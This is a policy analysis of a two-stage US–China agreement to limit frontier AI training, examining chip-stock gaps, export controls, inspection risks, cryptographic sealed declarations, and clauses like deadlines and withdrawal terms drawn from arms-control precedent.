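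A training limit also restricts how chips are used, while a production ban restricts only the making of new material. A country with an undeclared tonne of plutonium wouldn't violate a cut-off treaty unless it made more, but a country with 100,000 undeclared chips could use them to break a training limit within months. Leaving out existing stocks is therefore more dangerous for an AI agreement. That danger might also give governments a stronger reason to negotiate over stocks later, if suspicion didn't destroy the first agreement beforehand.

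AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, rejects the nuclear comparison altogether, for three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the main geopolitical use of nuclear fission is in weapons. AI also has no ingredient that governments can withhold as effectively as plutonium. Computing power comes closest, but smuggling, new producers and more efficient methods weaken controls on chips. Finally, even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

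The point about withholding ingredients is a serious objection to a worldwide system that tries to keep AI away from most countries, but it matters less for an agreement in which the United States and China limit themselves, since neither would depend on the other's lack of chips. The commentary instead recommends that governments copy bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. Those bodies work well when countries benefit from following the same rules, but they offer little guidance on how to stop a rival from secretly breaking a limit. The commentary calls superintelligence an unproven concept but accepts that it could give its creator a lasting advantage, which is the possibility that most worries supporters of a training limit.

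Its argument about gradual value suggests another difference. In 1972 the two superpowers had well over a thousand long-range missiles each, so a few hidden launchers wouldn't have changed the balance, and governments could tolerate some error in their counts. Once the known AI laboratories have stopped, however, one hidden cluster could overtake them all. War on the Rocks argues that some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and that an AI race one country might win for good may offer no similar basis for restraint.

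The article also discusses work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why some weapons are easier to limit than others. Missile silos are large, fixed in place and easy to recognise. In biotechnology, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector may learn commercial secrets. AI data centres are large enough to see easily, like silos, but their work is mixed with ordinary business, as in biotechnology. The success of the 1972 missile freeze is therefore better evidence that countries could find large clusters than that they could check what those clusters compute.

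### How much weight these cases can bear

Half a dozen treaties are too few to give a reliable success rate, and they aren't a random sample. They are all agreements that governments signed, while attempts to settle everything at once often produced no treaty to study. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international system of control was in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it would discuss inspections in detail, and they reached no agreement. A list of only partial treaties includes their long delays but leaves out the years that governments lost by holding out for more.

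It is also hard to know what would have happened without the partial treaties. The 1963 test ban may have reduced the pressure for a full ban, but without it, atmospheric tests could have continued for another decade. Insisting in 1994 that North Korea account for all its plutonium might have led to war rather than an honest inventory.

Several of the later successes aren't independent of each other. START I, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the complete test ban all came between 1991 and 1996, after the Cold War had ended, so their gaps of 19, 21 and 33 years mainly reflect when each first agreement was signed. The 1930 naval treaty also followed a change of leaders. In these four cases, the second agreement had to wait for a political change that the first agreement's negotiators couldn't have scheduled.

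## Would states with unequal chip stocks agree to declare them?

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, and it smuggled in many of its best ones or rents them abroad. An honest declaration would give Washington a list of them. China would learn less, because outsiders can already see much of the American stock. China also worries mainly about the size of that stock, which a count wouldn't change. Washington would therefore probably want a simple count more than Beijing would. Beijing would probably ask for looser export controls or a cap on American chips in return, but Washington has so far kept its main export controls out of the talks.

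### How large the gap is

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so in H100-equivalents the totals are 880,000 and 23 million. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's by this measure, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's range of estimates. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. It has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and using only Chinese memory could keep its output at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

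The gap in installed chips is smaller but still very large. In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the AI supercomputer capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, and China had 15%. According to the Russian outlet ServerNews, IFP has since estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. IFP estimated that Chinese developers have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and those rented abroad.

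Single sites differ just as much. By Epoch AI's November estimate, Huawei's Horinger data centre, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the site in August. Epoch AI expects about 104,000 by late December, when another building should open.

China is much closer to the United States in buildings and electricity than in chips. It has about 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and companies are building or have announced another 50 or so, while the United States has 56, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Financial Times reporting. New Chinese sites typically take 12 to 18 months to build, about six months less than American ones. If China obtained many more chips, it could probably put them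 to work quickly.

### Export controls and the move to Chinese chips

The United States loosened some limits on chip sales in 2026 and confirmed others. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to license sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Exporters must show that these sales don't leave American buyers short, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips remain off limits. In May, the bureau's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) made clear that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences for advanced chips.

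The bureau's rule of 16 November deals with rented chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Existing data centres have 90 days to comply. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it can use for frontier training. It also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or videos and doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States.

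Beijing wants to depend less on American chips anyway. It has let a few companies buy H200s in limited quantities, and Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market this year, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*. Data centres that choose Chinese processors can get lower taxes and cheaper electricity and water. James (2026) reported in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that, under the draft plan, the national network of data centres would use 80% domestic chips.

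There aren't yet enough Chinese-designed chips to meet demand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts this year's supply at up to 3.5 million and demand at far more than 5 million. But DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. If the training succeeds, Huawei's chips will matter much more to any limit on training.

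The move to domestic chips also makes China's stock harder for Washington to estimate. Nvidia has sales records for its chips, even if some of those chips later disappear, but no American company has such records for Huawei's.

### Who gains by waiting

A training limit would hold back American companies first, because they are ahead. Chinese developers could keep training until they reached the same limit. IFP estimates that their models are only about six and a half months behind, despite the much larger gap in computing power. That makes a first agreement attractive to Beijing.

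But American companies would still have their chips. They could use them to serve customers and to run AI systems that do research, and they could return to training quickly if the agreement collapsed. Suppose both countries then attempted a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the highest proposed threshold. At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per H100-equivalent, Colossus 2 could finish in roughly three months, while Horinger would need about three years even with its next building. China could train faster by combining several sites, but the United States could do the same.

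Delay would widen this difference if the first agreement did not limit chip production. If the United States received 72% of Nvidia's output, the same as its share of all AI computing power sold since 2022, three years of production at the 2026 rate would add about 50 million H100-equivalents to the American stock. Huawei's production over the same period would add 2.6 million to China's.

China couldn't expect to catch up this decade by waiting. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but Nvidia will also get more computing power out of each gigabyte of memory. Delay would still help China in other ways. As its smuggled chips aged, it would have less to hide, and more of its stock would be chips that foreigners can't trace.

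These incentives don't favour a prompt second agreement. American intelligence agencies would want an early count, before China's stock became harder to trace, but American companies and the military might be content to wait while their lead grew. China would have little reason to agree quickly to a count that left the American stock intact. It might want an agreement that also capped or reduced stocks, much as Pakistan wants a fissile material treaty to reduce India's advantage, but the United States would have more to lose from such an agreement.

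*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons states negotiate over weapons: disarmament, stability and advantage. Governments have often pursued more than one at a time. The United States might sincerely want a chip count to make a training limit more stable, but it could also use the count to enforce its export controls, and China would have good reason to suspect this.

### Why access can make agreement harder

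Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is what inspectors would learn besides whether a state is complying. A state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in, so fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why arms control is rare. But access that convinces a rival that the state is complying may also help the rival attack it or build weapons to counter the state's own.

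In their model, one state might arm secretly and another tries to catch it. The first condition for an agreement is that monitoring has to make cheating unattractive. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the condition is

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitors catch an effort that hasn't yet succeeded, and *S* is the benefit of keeping the agreement. *G* is the cheater's gain from success, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the benefit the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

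With λ = 0.2, *S* = 10 and *k* = 1, monitors need a 12.5% chance of catching an unfinished effort if success is worth 20, and a 62.5% chance if it is worth 40. A hidden AI cluster could be worth a great deal once all the known laboratories have stopped, so a training limit may require very good monitoring.

The other condition limits inspectors' access. They must not learn so much that their government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than this, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections reveal nothing useful except cheating, the two states can always find an acceptable agreement, however tempting it is to cheat.

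They test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections that might show how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them to keep watch on Germany. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

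A high training threshold is an attractive first stage partly because satellites can find the largest data centres and governments need to open only a few well-known sites. Counting all of a country's chips would require access to many more places. Reaching the first agreement wouldn't make that access any safer, although better satellites might reduce how much of it inspectors needed.

The theory also suggests that inspections would be riskier for China. Coe and Vaynman expect the danger to be greater in closed states and at sites run by the government or military. Most large American AI data centres belong to companies, and local permits and news reports already describe many of them. China's position is something like Britain's, because inspectors would see its weakness, although foreigners already know much about it. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch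 AI estimated Horinger's power use from the size of its cooling equipment and then worked out how many chips it could hold. China's overall shortage is fairly well known, but the locations of its smuggled chips are still secret.

Iraq's experience also suggests that if Beijing refused a chip count because it feared exposing its weaknesses, Washington might wrongly conclude that Beijing was hiding a training project.

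### What a chip inventory would reveal

Some kinds of information in a list of chips are much more sensitive than others. For each kind, the table shows what it would contribute to a count and what else a rival could learn from it.

| Information | How it helps inspectors | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| National total | Gives a baseline for later counts | How well export controls are working |
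| Chip types and serial numbers | Lets inspectors compare chips with sales records | Smuggling routes and the output of domestic factories |
| Location of each site | Lets inspectors visit and count | Targets in a war, and which sites do military work |
| Network connections | Shows which chips could train together | How quickly a country could restart training |
| Records of use | Help to detect banned training | Customers, research schedules and breakdowns |

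Military work would cause the most trouble. According to War on the Rocks, one cluster may serve ordinary customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. A government could ask to leave such sites out of its declaration, but even a small exemption might hide enough chips for a banned training run. At a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 32,000 H100-equivalents could complete one in a year.

War on the Rocks argues that better analysis would both ease the problem and worsen it. Inspectors could learn more from less data, but software that can spot a banned run in a set of totals can also infer from them how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. It can compare the totals with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A rival can also keep the data and analyse it again years later with better tools.

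This can become a cycle. A government that fears what its rival could infer will hand over less information. Its rival then has more doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more access. War on the Rocks argues that this happens but does not measure the effect. It probably applies more strongly to constant monitoring than to an occasional count, because a list of chips every few months reveals little about what a laboratory did in between.

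### Ways to reveal less

The simplest remedy is an aggregate declaration, in which a government gives national totals without naming sites. Fist and colleagues similarly argue that AI companies should publish industry-wide technical figures. They think leading companies in both countries already understand these figures well, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance. Something similar may be true of a national chip total, at least a rough one.

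Rounding would make an aggregate figure less useful, though. If China rounded its total to the nearest 100,000 H100-equivalents, the true number could be 50,000 higher, and that many extra chips would be more than enough for the 10²⁷ FLOP run described above. The figure could provide an early baseline, but inspectors would eventually need to check it on site.

A government could declare its chips gradually. It could prepare a complete list of sites, add random text to each entry so that nobody could guess the contents from a hash, and give its rival only the hashes. Inspectors would then choose a few entries, see those in full and visit the sites. The government couldn't alter the rest of the list afterwards without being found out. This keeps most locations secret for a while, but it doesn't reveal sites the government left off the list.

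Under managed access, the host controls what inspectors see during a visit. At a military data centre, the host might let them count the racks and read serial numbers but keep them away from screens, logs and staff. Inspectors could then confirm the stock without learning what the chips were doing. They would still learn where the site was, and they would need further checks to rule out banned training there.

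According to War on the Rocks, negotiators should go further and "separate the compliance signal from the secret". A monitoring device might read detailed records but report only whether they matched the declaration. The inspected country would also need to confirm what the device had collected, kept and sent out. Nobody yet knows whether such a system would work against a state that was trying to defeat it. Shih and colleagues, who include both Chinese and Western researchers, are studying tools both countries could trust. Their collaboration is encouraging, but neither government has committed to using such tools.

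### Chips in other countries

A count limited to American and Chinese territory would miss much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk reports that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at data centres linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is on the Indonesian island of Batam.

If Malaysia declared those chips and named the tenants, Washington could use the information to refuse licences. The data centres might then lose their biggest customers, so Malaysia would have its own reasons to declare little. The United States already collects some of this information without a treaty. Its November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Shipments to American-owned buyers there are exempt, but exporters must report them every month. Washington therefore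 has less need for China to declare chips in these countries than chips inside China.

### What each government might ask for

At talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to the removal of American export controls on chips, according to former Biden administration officials cited by The Korea Times. Chinese officials didn't raise the controls at the AI talks in New York in September 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China has become more confident that it can make its own chips.

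Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that China would like the United States to remove "containment measures" if it wants cooperation on AI. He said that dialogue on sensitive technical issues first requires "mutual political trust", NDTV reported. A chip inventory would be among the most sensitive of those issues.

After the November rule, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also called for consultation. China could retaliate strongly through its control over rare earths, which American manufacturers need. The trade truce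 that keeps those supplies flowing is due to expire in January unless the two governments extend it.

American officials treat the controls as a separate matter of national security. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that his side took them "off the table" in trade talks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping them because Huawei can't close the gap. Anthropic says the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it protects its lead in computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to keep that lead "as large as possible".

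Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that if a safety proposal also aims to preserve an American lead, China is likely to judge it partly by its effect on competition. If the United States asked China to list every chip while trying to cut off China's supply, the request would invite suspicion that it was meant to preserve that lead.

The most obvious trade would be for Washington to license chip sales to China in exchange for a declaration. This would be a large concession. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make at home until at least 2028. But licensed chips have known buyers and sales records, so they are much easier to count than smuggled chips or Huawei's. Washington could release them in small batches as inspectors confirmed each part of the Chinese declaration, and stop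 if the figures didn't match.

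## What changes between the two agreements, and clauses that could prevent a stall

If Washington and Beijing can't agree on such a trade at the outset, a training limit may have to run for some time without a chip count. Delay does have one advantage if inspectors track every new chip from the first day, because the uncounted chips then become a smaller share of the world's total each year. Suppose the world has 40 million H100-equivalents when the limit starts, all of them uncounted, and capacity then doubles every year. After three years the total is 320 million, and the uncounted 40 million are one eighth of it.

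Yearly doubling is a plausible assumption. Epoch AI's count of the world's AI computing capacity passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By early December, the rough estimate from Epoch's list of data centres was 37 million, with a range of 22 to 57 million. Capacity therefore grew by a factor of 1.5 to 3.8 in eleven months.

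But a smaller share doesn't make the old chips less dangerous. At the low end of Barnett's range, training would become three times as efficient every year, so the same hidden chips could do 27 times as much after three years. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could then train a model that would have needed 270,000 at the start. The table accounts for 9% of chips failing each year. It also shows the share if governments cap yearly production at a tenth of the original stock.

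| Years after the limit starts | Uncounted share if capacity doubles yearly | Uncounted share if production is capped | What the surviving old chips can do, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% | 2.7 times as much |
| 2 | 25% | 83% | 7.5 times |
| 3 | 12.5% | 77% | 20 times |
| 5 | 3% | 67% | 150 times |

The share matters mainly after someone cheats. A government that discovers a secret run can restart its own training, and it can respond faster if it has more known chips. In Gan's model, a country that starts six months behind and cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the most advanced AI built before the pause. The original leader resumes training when the pause ends and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human experts. Getting there first may not help much if the secret model is dangerous in the meantime.

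Growth in computing power also helps the cheater. In the same model, a secret project needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it begins when the pause does, 8.6 months if it begins a year later, and 5.7 months if it begins two years later. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If it doubled every three months, the last date at which the example agreement could hold would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A cap on chip production would slow this growth but leave the old chips dominant, so governments have to choose between the two problems.

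Time could also help if researchers used it to make monitoring cheaper. Halving the cost extends Gan's example to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These results depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so I'd rely on the direction of the effect but not the specific months.

### How quickly old chips disappear

Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years. According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, the investor Michael Burry and others consider two or three years realistic. The report also mentions a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. The blogger Sean Goedecke collected evidence that chips last longer. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip that Nvidia started making in 2020. Google has said some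 of its eight-year-old TPUs are still fully in use.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the end of a chip's life. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that each new generation of chips does more work per watt. A data centre with a limited power supply can therefore earn more by replacing chips that still function. Once an old chip's electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output, the chip's value approaches zero.

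A secret government project doesn't have to make a profit, so it could keep using chips after a company would have retired them. At a 9% annual failure rate, three quarters of its chips would still work after three years and about half after seven. I therefore wouldn't assume, based on commercial lifespans, that a hidden stock would be gone before a second agreement.

Ageing could even make such a cluster easier to assemble. The financial analyst Gil Luria told AFP that AI chips lose 85 to 90% of their market value within three to four years. An H100 that cost $30,000 new would then sell for $3,000 to $4,500. The 32,000 H100s needed to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would cost $96 million to $144 million, down from $960 million. The old chips would come on to the market as well-known data centres upgraded, so a first agreement would need to track old chips leaving those buildings as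 well as new ones entering.

### Stockpiling before a ban

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. One way is that a state expecting a worldwide ban buys chips beforehand so that it can keep some of them unmonitored. A two-stage plan gives it two chances to do this, before the training limit and again before the chip count.

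Stockpiling chips wouldn't take long. At 2026 production rates, Nvidia makes 32,000 H100-equivalents in about 12 hours, and Huawei makes that many in about two weeks. Stored chips use no electricity, so they would show none of the usual signs of a data centre until somebody installed them. Running chips in secret is harder. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that the Cheyenne Mountain military complex in Colorado probably has enough diesel generation for about 10,000 advanced chips, but that running them would burn roughly a tanker truck of fuel a day. A stockpile is therefore much easier to hide than a training run, and a state could keep one for years without breaking a limit that applies only to training.

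Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, because so few factories make the chips, while smuggled chips often have no formal records. A new manufacturing method could spread production more widely, but such methods have historically taken decades to mature.

He also sorts the ways of losing control by how hard they would be to undo. Governments that refuse inspections today can change their minds. Finding chips in a few hidden facilities would be difficult but possible with enough political support, but collecting chips spread among a great many owners might be impossible in practice. Better algorithms are almost impossible to take back. Counting chips late is therefore less worrying if they stay where they are until then. Barnett recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres, and suggests that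 the United States and China begin telling each other where their major data centres are.

### Replacing old chips with ones that can't train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper. Factories would switch to inference-only chips, which can run models but aren't practical for training them, and existing chips would be gradually retired. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the pause might last ten years.

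Some chips of this kind already exist. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto startup Taalas with the weights of one small Meta model permanently built into its circuits. It can't run any other model, although it accepts small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour. Developers now replace their models so often that such a chip is soon out of date, but a training pause would largely remove that problem. Other chips sold for running models are less reliable as a safeguard. Scher and Thiergart note that someone has already shown how to train on Amazon's Inferentia chips, and they estimate that suitable inference-only chips are one to four years away.

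The old chips would have to serve the world's users until then. Replacing 37 million H100-equivalents at Nvidia's 2026 production rate would take about another year and a half, so the process would end roughly two and a half to five and a half years after it started. Throughout that time, the old chips would be all of the world's training capacity, because nobody would be adding to it.

The plan therefore also needs a chip count. Fithian says governments would have to find and register "the vast majority" of existing chips. He expects paper trails to make this fairly easy, since American businesses that buy $10 million of computers report them to the tax authorities to claim the deduction. This should work well for American companies but not for smuggled chips or a government's own secret purchases. Members of the research group concede in Mint that countries might not keep to a pause without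 a comprehensive enough census.

Fithian and Holliday's main reassurance is that frontier training runs are very large. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. These estimates might persuade Washington that China couldn't secretly move ahead of the frontier, but they give Beijing no comparable assurance about American companies.

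Training methods could also improve a lot in ten years. If they became 1.6 times as efficient each year, the lowest of the published estimates, old chips could do 110 times as much by the end. If efficiency tripled each year, they could do about 59,000 times as much. The research group accepts that the length of the pause depends on how fast efficiency improves. A decade seems realistic only if governments also slow research on training methods or find nearly all the old chips early.

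### Tracking, records and a freeze on movement

A first agreement can't force anyone to accept a second. It can, however, preserve the information that a later count would need.

The most useful clause would probably combine production tracking with an order to keep old sales records. This would address one cause of delay, because chips get harder to count as the stock grows and paperwork disappears. Chipmakers, server manufacturers, resellers and cloud companies would have to keep their records but wouldn't yet have to show them to a foreign government. The order wouldn't need to go back very far, because Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's sales since 2022 cover a very large majority of its chips still in use.

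The United States could start checking exported AI chips before any agreement. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where the chips are, who controls them and what they are used for, all of which could be working in about a year. The Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could do the checking, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the same methods could help monitor future international agreements.

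This clause would fail if China kept its own factories closed to inspectors, because Huawei's new chips would keep adding to the uncounted stock while American chips were recorded. Old records can also be false, and they usually identify only the first buyer. The clause does nothing about chips that a state hid before the clause took effect, so it would help to start tracking chips during the negotiations.

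A ban on moving large clusters without notice would stop owners from dispersing chips before the count. The ban could require 14 days' notice, as the MIRI draft does, but apply only to sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders can find most sites of that size. The ban should also cover sales and scrapping. Otherwise, a data centre could dispose of 50,000 old chips during a routine upgrade and nobody would know where they went.

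Satellite images can show trucks and new buildings, but not which racks have left a hall. Enforcing the ban would therefore require cameras or resident inspectors, as well as an initial count of the chips there. Companies would also object to waiting for permission to replace equipment. A government could address most of these concerns by allowing local chip counts at large sites. Inspectors need those counts anyway to check for banned training.

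### A sealed declaration

A government may refuse to have its chips counted because it fears the count would show a rival where its military sites are. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a way around this problem for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the beginning of talks, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would become a target list if the talks collapsed. Under the proposed scheme, North Korea would commit itself to the full list immediately and reveal it piece by piece.

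The scheme covers the country with a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart. Every point gets an entry, even if nothing is there. A computer hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes the results, and continues until a single hash remains. The government publishes only this last hash, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper and would change if any entry changed. It can later reveal one entry by showing its contents and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the published one.

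Including the empty points makes it possible to test for missing sites. If American intelligence suspected a location, it would send North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether that location was on its list. If it wasn't, inspectors would make a special visit. Neither step reveals anything about the other sites. Each entry can also have several layers, so a government could first reveal that a site exists and later what it contains.

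The method would work on a larger scale. A rectangular grid covering China at the same resolution would have about eight million points, and proving one entry would take 24 hashes, which is trivial for a computer. Both countries could deposit such a list of their chips in the first few months of a training limit. Each would have to count its own chips first, but its rival would learn nothing until the two countries agreed to open some entries.

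The order in which inspectors visit sites greatly affects their chance of catching a false declaration. Suppose a country lists 200 sites and gives false chip numbers for ten of them. If inspectors visit 20 at random, they have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one false entry. If the country chooses the order, it can leave all ten until last. Philippe and colleagues recognise that random choice would give more confidence but expect North Korea might insist on starting with sites that are already known.

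When a suspected site turns out to be on the sealed list, the original scheme lets both sides wait for a later inspection. Waiting is safe for stored warheads, but a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in four months. A cheating government could list its secret cluster accurately and train on it until the entry came up for inspection. An AI agreement would therefore have to let inspectors check within days what a suspected site was doing, whether or not it was on the list.

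The North Korean plan also assumes that nothing moves between sites, but data centres receive and discard chips all the time. Governments would have to deposit new lists regularly and explain any changes from the previous ones. The more recent *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would come closer to real-time tracking while keeping sensitive details secret. A similar system might work for chips, many of which already have serial numbers.

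### Deadlines and penalties

Sealed lists and good records won't help if governments never use them. A duty to negotiate the second agreement by a fixed date would at least prevent the kind of open-ended delay that followed the 1963 test ban, which set no date. But a government can satisfy that duty by attending every meeting, without agreeing to anything.

A standing body with a specific task might do better. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that governments restrict training immediately and create an organisation to work out when they could safely relax the limit. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they committed to cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. While the first agreement is in force, a similar organisation could write the rules for counting chips, such as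 which chips to include and how to convert them to a common unit. This would remove technical excuses for delay, though either government could still reject the organisation's work.

An expiry date puts more pressure on both sides. Finke proposes a five-year term, which the parties could agree to extend by two years if they hadn't settled the conditions for relaxing the limit. A fixed term is easy to verify, has many precedents, and can reduce the temptation to cheat. In Gan's example, a secret project that begins with the pause needs 12 months to catch up, so if the leader is free to restart sooner, the project can't overtake it while it is paused.

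Renewal weakens this protection because a secret project keeps the progress it has made. A project that starts at the first anniversary would need only 8.6 months, so a second one-year term would be too long. If a high compute threshold can make up for a missing chip count for only six months to a little over a year, the first term should be about that long. Finke's five-year term would suit an agreement under which inspectors already knew where the chips were.

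An expiry date could fail in two ways. Governments might keep observing the training limit without the chip count, much as they kept observing the 1972 Interim Agreement after its term ran out, or they might let the limit lapse. Finke warns that companies expecting a lapse would spend the time before it preparing for a burst of development, and that the deadline would give lobbyists a date to organise around. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term. A five-year extension took effect only two days before that term ended, but Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

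Negotiators could try to avoid this choice with a training threshold that tightens automatically until both sides accept a count. The aim would be to press a government that benefits from its uncounted chips to stop delaying. This has two problems. First, if methods improve tenfold a year, the threshold has to fall tenfold a year just to keep stopping the same models, so it would have to fall faster to work as a penalty. Second, a lower threshold is harder to check without a count, and the cuts would come when the two governments trusted each other least. At 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors can miss 32,000 H100-equivalents and still have a year's warning. After two tenfold cuts, they can miss only 320.

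A penalty that inspectors could check at known sites would avoid that problem. For example, both countries could switch off a tenth of their declared or visible chips for every three months without a count. But the same percentage wouldn't burden both countries equally. A tenth of the American stock at the end of 2025 was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, while China's whole stock, including smuggled chips, was about 1.8 million. Beijing might be happy to let such a penalty continue. Halting the installation of new chips would also deprive the United States of more hardware, although it would make it harder for China to catch up. I don't see a penalty that would clearly put the same pressure on both.

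### Leaving before the count

A government that dislikes the coming chip count can also withdraw. Arms control treaties usually allow this when "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Finke would require four months' notice, based on the fastest known construction time for a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started building. About 72% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

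Four months is also about how long 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would need to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so a country with that many could give notice and have a new model ready on the day it left. The MIRI draft's stricter exit terms depend on a register of clusters. Without one, negotiators could at least require that inspections and production tracking continue throughout the notice period and that the departing government open its sealed declaration. The government could still refuse, and nobody else could read the declaration.
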